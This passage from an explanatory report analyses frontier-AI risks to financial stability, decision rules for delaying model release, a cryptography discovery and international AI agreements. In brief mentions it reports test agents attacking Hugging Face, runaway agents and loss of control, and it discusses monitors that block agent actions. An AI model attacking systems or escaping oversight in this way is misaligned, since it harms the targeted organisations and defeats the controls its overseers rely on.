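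- Some jurisdictions have better access than others. European banks depend on foreign developers, as they found when they lost access in June. The ESRB wants timely access for the whole EU, because access for only some banks or member states would fragment the single market. The note adds that weak defences could raise European banks' funding costs and drive business abroad.
- Attackers can adopt new tools faster than defenders. A criminal can use a model immediately, while a bank has to keep its services running and wait for suppliers. Some of the delay comes from regulations that require banks to test changes.
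- Large institutions can prepare more easily than small ones. Security licences, specialist staff and dealings with regulators have fixed costs that weigh more heavily on a small bank. Its weakness can also endanger others, because the system is so interconnected.

The second asymmetry is the main reason the ESRB expects attackers to benefit first. It expects defenders to benefit gradually over the next few years, as banks learn to find and repair flaws with AI. That is plausible, but the ESRB does not estimate how large the attackers' advantage will be. How long the danger lasts also depends on things banks can change, such as how much of their patch testing they automate.

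### Three scenarios without probabilities

The ESRB illustrates the danger with three invented scenarios:

| Scenario | Attackers | Targets | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradual erosion of trust | Criminals after money | Smaller banks, investment firms and other non-banks, crypto companies | One bank fails, some crypto companies go bankrupt, and customers move money to larger banks |
| Strategic espionage | Intelligence services of highly capable states | Large banks and financial authorities | Services keep running, but foreign competitors gain from stolen information |
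| Coordinated disruption | A state with second-tier cyber capabilities | Payment, clearing and settlement systems | Severe short-term and long-term damage across the system |

In the espionage scenario, spies establish themselves in most large banks and financial authorities within three months. The banks notice anomalies but generally dismiss them as noise. In the third scenario, the attacking state fears its model will soon leak, so it strikes earlier than planned. It spreads false information to increase public alarm, then leaks the model so that criminals and activists can join the attack.

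The ESRB's scenarios are meant to help authorities discuss how an attack might spread and what would make it worse. A central bank could use the third scenario, for example, to check whether it has a way to reassure the public while payments are down. The ESRB does not assign the scenarios probabilities or claim that they cover every possibility.

In all three scenarios, European institutions lack authorised access to comparable models, so the scenarios can show why access might matter but not how much it would help. A fourth scenario, in which banks had the same models as the attackers but still patched slowly, would test whether access or patching is the greater problem.

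### What supervisors asked banks to do

On the day the ESRB published its warning, the European Central Bank (ECB) wrote to the chief executives of the large euro-area banks it supervises directly. In the letter, *Addressing AI-enabled cybersecurity threats*, Supervisory Board chair Buch (2026) asked each bank for an action plan by 31 October. The plan had to set out concrete measures, the people responsible, the resources and a timetable.

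In the short term, banks should protect their internet-facing systems, patch faster and on a larger scale, improve their monitoring, and check whether their suppliers are ready. In the longer term, they should replace outdated technology and practise recovering from attacks. The letter advises them to assume that attackers will get past their outer defences, and so to segment their networks to limit how far an intruder can move.

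To free up time for banks, the ECB also postponed its annual questionnaire on technology risk from September 2026 to February 2027 and offered to consider adjusting inspections case by case. It planned to compare all the action plans and share its conclusions with the banks.

The letter did not go to the smaller banks that the ESRB considers less well equipped. The European Supervisory Authorities' *ESA statement on frontier AI models* (2026) says only that other authorities "may" set similar expectations. If they don't, the strictest demands will apply to the banks best able to meet them, and the banks in the first scenario will remain exposed.

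The Bank of England, the FCA and the UK Treasury had already urged firms in May to speed up patching and use automated defences, according to Digital Watch's *UK financial regulators highlight operational risks linked to frontier AI*. In its half-yearly report in July, the Bank named AI-driven exuberance in markets and corporate debt as risks, alongside cyber threats, according to The News International's *Bank of England warns AI poses growing threat to financial stability* (2026). A fall in overvalued AI shares could hurt banks even if no model did anything dangerous, so it could be a systemic risk in the financial sense but not under the AI Act.

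The Financial Stability Board, an international advisory body, addressed the issue in a letter to G20 finance ministers and central bank governors dated 28 August. Its chair, Bank of England governor Andrew Bailey, wrote that risks from frontier AI "will not respect national borders" (quoted in Fitzgerald, 2026, *New AI models pose risk to global financial system*). He was especially concerned that many firms rely on the same few technology suppliers. *Financial Stability Board Sounds the Alarm Over Frontier AI Risks* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that the letter stressed the ability to restore critical systems from "bare metal", meaning machines with nothing installed. That ability would help after any destructive attack, whether or not AI was involved.

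### AI investors in a simulated run

AI could also destabilise markets without an attack, if investors let it decide when to sell. In *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence*, Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) tested this with a simulated mutual fund. The research appeared in an ECB bulletin, but the views are the economists' own.

Each AI investor decides whether to take its money out early or stay until the fund's investment pays off. Staying is less attractive if the investment is weak or if many others leave. In theory, everyone should leave when the investment is very weak and stay when it is very strong. In between, there are two stable outcomes, because each investor should do what it expects the others to do. Either they all stay or they all leave, as in a bank run.

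The economists compared Q-learning with language models. Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning, learns the value of each action by trial and error. Language models read a description of the situation and reason about what to do. The table includes further results from *Ex Machina*, the longer working paper by Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues.

| Situation | Q-learning investors | Language-model investors |
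|---|---|---|
| No default risk, and everyone knows how strong the investment is | All switch from leaving to staying at the same point | Agree when it is very weak or very strong, but split in between |
| The investment may default | All leave, even when it is strong | Behave much as before |
| Each investor gets a slightly different, imprecise signal of its strength | Some keep leaving when staying would be better for all | Mostly agree, close to the theory |

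Q-learning investors leave too often because of how they update their estimates:

new estimate = old estimate + α × (payoff − old estimate)

where α is the learning rate. Suppose leaving always pays 1, while staying pays 2 in four cases out of five and nothing in the fifth, an average of 1.6. An investor with α = 0.5 that correctly values staying at 1.6 will cut its estimate to 0.8 after a single default. Leaving now looks better, so it leaves, and it never discovers its mistake unless it sometimes experiments. Economists call this the hot stove effect, after a cat that burns itself once and then avoids cold stoves too.

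The language models avoided this trap but were harder to predict. Even identical models with identical instructions formed different expectations about what the others would do. The economists inferred these expectations by having another language model analyse the models' written reasoning, which may not reveal everything that drove their choices. When the models received slightly different private signals, they had a basis for choosing and behaved more alike.

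Anand and colleagues suggest that markets may need circuit breakers, which pause trading during a panic. Their game is too simple to estimate how often runs would happen, and real trading systems are more complex than Q-learning. But it shows that a supervisor needs to know how many investors use AI and which kind they use.

Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, look at what happens when many agents share one underlying model. The two Federal Reserve economists, writing in a personal capacity, estimate the expected harm from a single agent as

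probability of a harmful action × severity × how far the harm reaches

If agents share a model, a flaw in it can make them all fail together, and adding more agents doesn't reduce that risk. Nagaraj and Lee conclude that monitoring cannot remove the risk, so regulators should limit dependence on any one model in advance.

That conclusion assumes that no review can stop an irreversible action in time. Anthropic's tests of live blocking suggest that monitors sometimes can. The numbers in this preliminary paper are only illustrative, and its mathematics has not been fitted to real data. The fund simulations show that agents running the same model don't always act alike, although a shared security flaw could still expose all of them.

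### A rating without a scale

The financial authorities' approach fills a gap in the tests that AI companies run. A company can measure whether its model breaks into a simulated network, but it cannot see which banks share a supplier or how quickly their customers would withdraw money. Supervisors have much of this information. Their approach also works for open-weight models, because a bank can strengthen its defences even if no one can still control the model.

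The rating's main weakness is that the ESRB doesn't define "severe". Neither the warning nor the press release links the rating to a size of loss, a probability or a time period. As with other verbal estimates, board members may mean quite different things by the word, and outsiders can't tell what would justify lowering the rating.

The ESRB could reasonably reply that there are no past cases to calculate a probability from, and that waiting for one would defeat the purpose of a warning. But it could add numbers to its scenarios without estimating how likely each scenario is. For example, it could ask how many hours a payment system can be down before employers miss payday, or what share of its deposits a small bank can lose in a day before it runs out of cash.

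According to Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026), the Bank of England will include frontier AI threats in its 2027 test of how well firms keep services running, and is preparing an exercise in which authorities respond to several cyber incidents at once.

### Have attackers gained more since July?

Evidence since the warning strongly supports the early links in the ESRB's chain. Epoch AI's Firefox experiment and the latest results from AISI's hardest test network show how capable the tools have become, but not how often criminals use them successfully against banks.

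Hugging Face's use of an open-weight model in July suggests that defenders have gained too, but banks still depend on their suppliers to write patches. On 3 December, *European regulators warned financial firms face AI cyber crisis* (Clancy, 2026) reported calls for authorities to find "quick and dirty" answers and to act on poor patching by big technology companies.

The ESRB issued another warning in early December, this time about a possible triple shock to the financial system, with cyberattacks and AI among the causes (iefimerida.gr's *Κίνδυνος τριπλού σοκ για το ευρωπαϊκό χρηματοπιστωτικό σύστημα* (2026)). This shows that the ESRB is still concerned, but it is not independent evidence that the first warning was right.

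Supervisors could test the ESRB's judgement with data from banks. DORA requires financial firms to report major technology incidents, so authorities can compare the number of successful attacks before and after spring 2026. They can also ask how long banks take to install critical patches, and how often attackers exploit the flaws before banks patch them. A rise in attacks would not prove that frontier models were responsible, because victims often don't know what tools an attacker used. But if losses stayed flat while the models kept improving, it would suggest that banks are adapting faster, or criminals are adopting the new tools more slowly, than the ESRB expected.

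## How the danger of release is set against the cost of delay

A developer may finish a model whose tests found no serious problem but could not rule one out. The developer, or a regulator with power over it, can then choose between immediate release and more testing. Release could lead to a disaster if the safeguards fail, while delay leaves defenders and customers without the model and may let a rival catch up. People who agree on all the facts can still decide differently because they use different decision rules.

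### One choice, two rules

In an invented example, the safeguards have a chance p of failing, which would cause harm H = 100 (in, say, billions of dollars). More testing would prevent a share r = 0.8 of that harm, because testers would find and repair most of the weaknesses. The delay costs L = 30, in the same units, whether or not there are weaknesses to find.

| | Loss if the safeguards hold | Loss if the safeguards fail |
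|---|---|---|
| Release now | 0 | 100 |
| Delay | 30 | 50 |

The 50 in the last row is the cost of the delay plus the 20 of harm that testing does not prevent.

One rule is to choose the smaller expected loss. Releasing now has an expected loss of 100p, and delaying has one of 30 + 20p. Delay is better when

p × r × H > L, so 80p > 30 and p > 0.375

The minimax regret rule doesn't require a value for p. Regret is the difference between what a decision-maker loses and the least they could have lost in the same circumstances. If the safeguards fail, a developer that released the model loses 100 instead of 50, a regret of 50. If they hold, a developer that delayed loses 30 instead of nothing, a regret of 30. The rule chooses the option whose largest possible regret is smallest, so here it favours delay. For other values of L, the largest regret is 80 − L for release and L for delay, so the rule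 favours release once L exceeds 40.

Either rule can favour release when the other favours delay. When p is 0.1 and L is 30, expected loss favours release (a loss of 10, against 32 for delay), but minimax regret favours delay. When p is 0.6 and L is 45, expected loss narrowly favours delay (a loss of 57, against 60 for release), but minimax regret favours release.

With only two options and two outcomes, minimax regret always gives the same answer as minimizing expected loss with p, the probability that the safeguards fail, set to 0.5. That may be reasonable for a regulator who knows nothing about p, but not for one with good evidence that the safeguards fail once in a thousand cases.

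Minimax regret also has a stranger weakness, which is that adding an option nobody should take can change its choice between the other options. Suppose the developer could also publish the model's weights, which would bring a gain of 40 if nothing went wrong and a loss of 200 otherwise. The rule rejects this option because its largest regret is 150. But the option raises the largest regret of delaying from 30 to 70, since a developer that delays now also misses the gain of 40. The largest regret of an ordinary release stays at 50, so the rule switches from delay to release.

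### Precaution and the value of waiting

The precautionary principle has mild and strict versions. Under the mild version, which governments adopted in the 1992 Rio Declaration on the environment, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. A strict version is to avoid the worst possible outcome. In the example, that means delaying if L is below 80, however small p is.

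The strict version has a problem because delay can also end in disaster. If an enemy could use the waiting time for an attack that causes a loss of 120, the worst outcome comes from delay, and the same rule favours immediate release. Imagining a bigger catastrophe on one side can therefore reverse the answer.

A regulator can also ask what it would learn by waiting. Suppose p is 0.3 and L is 30 again, so releasing now has an expected loss of 30 and the full delay one of 36. A short test costs 5 and shows for certain whether the safeguards would fail. The developer then releases the model if it passes and delays it if it doesn't. The expected loss is

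5 + 0.3 × 50 = 20

which is better than either of the original options. Real tests miss things, but even one that caught only half of the failures would bring the expected loss down to 27.5. The test has to catch more than a third to be worth its cost. It is worthless when no result would change the decision, or when the danger is tiny to begin with. At p = 0.01, releasing now has an expected loss of 1, which is less than the test costs.

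Waiting is also worth less when the developer can withdraw a model after release. If the developer runs the model on its own servers and could withdraw it after a fifth of the harm had occurred, the release would do at most 20 in harm, less than the loss from delay. If the developer publishes the weights, it can't withdraw them, and the harm could reach the full 100. The same model could therefore be ready for release as an online service but not as a download.

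### Which rule regulators use

The AI Act, SB 53 and Executive Order 14409 do not state how officials should weigh the danger of a release against the cost of delaying it. Their general rules for making policy give some indication.

American agencies assess regulations under Circular A-4, White House guidance from 2003 that the Trump administration restored in 2025. They estimate the expected costs and benefits of a rule and its alternatives. They may also consider waiting for better data, and weigh what they would learn against what would be lost by waiting. This is close to the expected-loss rule with a short test. But the guidance applies to formal regulations, and the federal government has handled frontier models mainly through a voluntary scheme and letters to individual companies.

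The EU treaties require EU institutions to respect proportionality. Courts ask whether a measure can achieve its aim, whether a milder one would work as well, and whether the burden is excessive. In the example, the Commission would have to consider options between full release and full delay. Suppose that limiting the model to verified users costs 5 and reduces the harm from 100 to 40. This option's expected loss is 5 + 40p, which is lower than that of full delay for every p, and lower than that of full release once p exceeds about 0.08.

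The Commission's 2000 communication on the precautionary principle also rules out the strict version. Under it, officials should examine the costs and benefits of acting and of not acting before they take precautionary measures, and should review those measures as the science develops. The EU approach therefore resembles a comparison of expected losses, but without numerical estimates.

US national security officials have not published a comparable rule. The Commerce Department's June order against Anthropic relied partly on a regulation about "unacceptable risk", but that regulation gives no method for weighing the risk against the downsides of a restriction. In public, the administration mostly stresses the downsides of delay. President Trump told the UN General Assembly in September that he would not stifle something "bigger than the industrial revolution" (Roytburg, 2026, *Trump calls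 AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'*).

Officials may be more cautious in private. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reports that the National Security Agency (NSA) examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and occasionally slows them, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. VandeHei names no sources or models. If the report is right, officials sometimes decide that a model is dangerous enough to justify delay, but outsiders cannot tell what rule they use or whether they apply it consistently.

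Any of these rules requires someone to compare very different harms on one scale. Ziosi and colleagues describe the principle of "globally at least equivalent" from older safety standards, under which a risk may be acceptable if risks elsewhere fall by at least as much. A regulator could use it to accept a model that helps criminals write phishing emails but helps banks repair many more flaws. For frontier AI, no agreed criteria exist for adding up financial losses, deaths and lost rights. It is also unclear whether one unacceptable risk should make the whole model unacceptable.

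### Three positions

People who put caution first argue that releasing a model too early is a worse mistake than waiting too long, because a developer that waits can still release later, but nobody can recall published weights or a leaked weapon design. Since tests cannot yet show that the probability of harm, p, is small, they think the developer should have to make the case for release. In September 2026 the leaders of Norway and Finland, with 18 other countries and the European Commission, called for mandatory testing before release and for independent evaluators with enough access to judge the risks (President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026)). ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026) reported that the heads of major AI firms also pleaded with the United Nations to set controls.

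A delay protects the public only from harm that a release would cause. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were being tested, and most of them ran on a model that OpenAI never meant to release. Ziosi and colleagues note that outsiders know far less about how companies decide to use a model internally than about how they decide to release one. A cautious policy that covers only releases would leave the danger from internal use in place and might prolong it, because the company would keep using the model in-house.

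Those who put speed first reply that delay causes certain losses, while the disaster is hypothetical. They argue that every month without a better model, software companies leave unrepaired the flaws it would have found, and researchers miss discoveries. They also argue that restrictions mainly affect honest users, because criminals don't wait for a regulator's permission. US under secretary of state Jacob Helberg argued in June that governments should see AI mainly as an opportunity, and that a country's sovereignty depends on its ability to contribute to future breakthroughs (IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026)). Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, has called fears about AI overblown.

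This position is convincing when a developer can undo a failure quickly. It is weaker for models with strong cyber skills, which the US government has itself restricted. The June order makes little sense if officials believe that p is close to zero or that delay always does too much harm.

Supporters of conditional rules would start with light duties and tighten them when a test or an incident shows that the danger has grown. Such a rule imposes little burden if the pessimists are wrong. It should also relax when the evidence improves, for example once a developer has fixed the weakness that led to a restriction. The 30-day US review could serve as the short test in the example if the government had the power to act on a bad result.

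Conditional rules depend on noticing the evidence in time. Anthropic took about seven months to find one of its break-ins, and OpenAI staff saw warning signs weeks before the Hugging Face attack but did not stop it. A rule that takes effect only after harm occurs cannot prevent a one-time disaster. The triggers therefore have to be early signs, such as a dangerous ability in a test, and officials need to decide beforehand how to respond to each one.

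All three positions are compatible with the expected-loss rule. The table keeps H at 100 and r at 0.8 and uses invented values for the rest.

| Position | p | L | Expected loss if released now | Expected loss if delayed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caution first | 0.5 | 10 | 50 | 20 |
| Speed first | 0.05 | 60 | 5 | 61 |
| Conditional rules | 0.3 | 30 | 30 | 36 |

In the last row, the two losses are so close that the short test, with an expected loss of 20, is the best choice. Much of the dispute is therefore about the inputs, and evidence could narrow it. Records of how often safeguards fail in use would help estimate p, and measurements of the gap between countries would help estimate L.

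Reversibility is harder to settle, because wrongly releasing a model and wrongly delaying it can both cause permanent harm. A rival that gets ahead for six months may learn secrets that it keeps after losing its lead. The share of harm that delay prevents, r, is also in dispute. The marginal-risk argument is that criminals can already get an equally dangerous model elsewhere, in which case r might be only 0.2. Even if the safeguards were certain to fail, a delay that costs 30 would then prevent only 20 in harm, so it would not be worthwhile.

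### The cryptography warning of December 2026

Encryption protects bank payments and private messages by relying on mathematical problems that attackers can't solve in any practical amount of time. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement that their researchers had separately found weaknesses while testing unreleased models (Anthropic, 2026). The findings mean that some of these problems may be easier to solve than people thought. The weaknesses do not affect the US government's standards for post-quantum cryptography, a newer kind of encryption meant to withstand quantum computers.

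The companies had already told the government about their progress. According to *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026), the New York Times reported on 3 December that the NSA had asked both companies to pause their cryptography research and to keep any further work within a small team that coordinated with the agency. VandeHei adds that Google had reported similar but lesser progress, and that it is unclear whether every company paused. None of them had broken encryption, but they thought they plausibly could with enough computing power.

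On 8 December, Barrett (2026) wrote in *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* that the NSA was disputing reports that it had asked for a pause. The joint statement does not mention a pause.

On 2 December the NSA and two other federal bodies said there was no immediate and widespread threat, but a separate NSA notice called the discoveries "a significant threat" to systems that protect sensitive information (The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026)). Both could be true if the danger is serious but some way off. A spy agency can record encrypted messages today and read them years later if it learns how, so a future attack is already a concern for messages that must stay secret for years.

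This also makes the harm hard to undo. Organisations that replace their encryption still cannot make messages secret again after someone has read them. US intelligence officials feared that China could steal the companies' work, according to VandeHei. If theft is likely and a pause would leave less to steal, p and r are both high, and there is a good case for stopping.

*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) argues against slowing research. Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for work on the foundations of cryptography, does support careful disclosure when a discovery could threaten systems in use, because people need time to assess and repair them. But cryptographers trust a system because many experts have tried and failed to break it, and no one can assume that a mathematical discovery will stay inside one country or a few laboratories.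 Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, so she has a commercial interest in the field, though her argument does not depend on it.

In the example's terms, Goldwasser thinks r is low and L is high. Suppose a pause would prevent 80% of the harm if only American companies could make the discovery, but there is a 50% chance that a rival makes it anyway. The pause then prevents only 40% of the harm on average, and p would have to exceed 0.75, rather than 0.375, to justify a cost of 30. Defenders would also lose the warning that the research gives them.

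Anthropic and OpenAI restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models instead of announcing a pause. They are not publishing their methods or exactly when they made the discoveries, and they are adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks. Both plan to move their own systems to post-quantum encryption by the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they intended. They cite Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research won't prevent adversaries from making similar discoveries.

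Secrecy also hinders defenders. Because the companies have not named the affected algorithms, an organisation can't tell which of its systems to replace first. The Rupture Brief points out that bitcoin relies on elliptic-curve mathematics to prove that an owner approved a payment, and that the statement does not reveal whether this mathematics is affected. But a detailed list might also show attackers where to look.

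A short pause to secure the findings would be easy to defend, but a pause long enough to protect everyone is harder to justify because it would have to last until most organisations had changed their encryption. Even the two companies that found the weaknesses had expected to need years for this change, and many others will be slower. Chinese models seem to trail American ones by only four to eight months, so Chinese researchers could plausibly make the same discoveries long before the pause ended. The public evidence so far therefore supports faster migration to new encryption and tighter secrecy more strongly than a long halt to research.

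### How an agreement could make delay cheaper

One argument against delay is the fear that others will not wait. In the race model, rivalry leads teams to take fewer precautions than they would alone. If rival countries agreed to hold back similar models for the same period, none would fall behind the others.

Suppose that 20 of the 30 units in L come from losing ground to a rival, and the other 10 from giving defenders and customers the model later. If the rival also waits, L drops to 10, so delay is worthwhile once p exceeds 0.125 instead of 0.375. An agreement to wait can also raise r, because a delay prevents more harm if nobody else releases an equally dangerous model in the meantime.

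In their appeal, the Norwegian and Finnish leaders propose a first step towards such an agreement. They ask UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when models cross capability thresholds. They also want governments to share reports of serious safety incidents. They do not specify who would run the institution, what its inspectors could see or what would happen to a country that broke the rules. Australia, Canada, Germany, Singapore and South Africa were among the countries that signed, but the United States and China did not.

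The US government opposes international control of AI in principle. Trump told the UN General Assembly on 22 September that the United States rejects any "globalist scheme" to control the technology. He promised that the country would keep its lead "in a safe and responsible manner" (Xinhua, *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI*, 2026). The next day, the Security Council held its first meeting devoted to the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, including loss of control. White House science adviser Michael Kratsios warned there that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (Center on International Cooperation, *From the General Assembly to the Security Council*, 2026).

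The American objection is easiest to understand as a worry that other countries wouldn't comply. The United States leads, so it would give up the most by waiting, and would lose its lead for nothing if others cheated. A UN body could also give countries without frontier companies a say over American ones. China is not opposed to international oversight within a UN framework, according to The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026). But a country that is behind has more to gain from a joint delay, so China's position doesn't prove that it would comply.

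Narrower agreements have been easier to reach. After a summit in Washington in late September, the United States and China announced a communication channel for AI incidents and a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with a meeting planned for November (Wu, 2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*). The two governments' statements, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are nearly identical, except that the White House uses Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence". The channel could stop one country from mistaking the other's runaway agents for a deliberate attack, but it does little to reduce L because it doesn't oblige either country to delay anything.

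In October Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, proposed a voluntary pilot in which countries would share reports of AI failures and near misses. *Wong Proposes Voluntary Pilot to Share Cross-Border AI Incident Reports* (EconoTimes, 2026) says the pilot would start with common categories and a secure way to report. Finland and Norway expected talks between experts to follow but set no timetable. *Finland's AI Safety Push* (Teige, 2026) reports that on 9 November governments, researchers and large AI companies promised in Paris to check the strongest models for dangerous abilities and to warn one another when something goes seriously wrong. Shared reports would give everyone a better estimate of p, even without an agreement to delay.

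To lower L, a country needs good reason to believe that its rival is really waiting. Let q be the chance that the rival complies, so that the expected cost of delay is

L = 10 + 20 × (1 − q)

If p is 0.2, delay prevents 16 in expected harm, so it is worthwhile only if q is above 0.7. Suppose a country starts out thinking that compliance is as likely as not. An inspection that would catch 60% of violations, and never raises a false alarm, finds nothing. The chance that the rival is complying rises to

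0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4) = 0.71

An imperfect inspection could therefore be enough to make a joint delay worthwhile, as long as the rival can't learn to evade it.

How hard an agreement would be to inspect depends on what it restricts. Anyone can see whether a company has released a model to the public, but a government could keep using an unreleased one in secret. A limit on large training runs would address the danger earlier. Inspectors could look for the chips and electricity these runs need, but they would also have to find computing power that companies rent abroad or obtain through smuggling. And they would have to tell training from ordinary use without learning a company's secrets, which neither the United States nor China would readily expose. A pause in cryptographic research would be even harder to verify, because a small team could continue the work in private with a model it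 already had.
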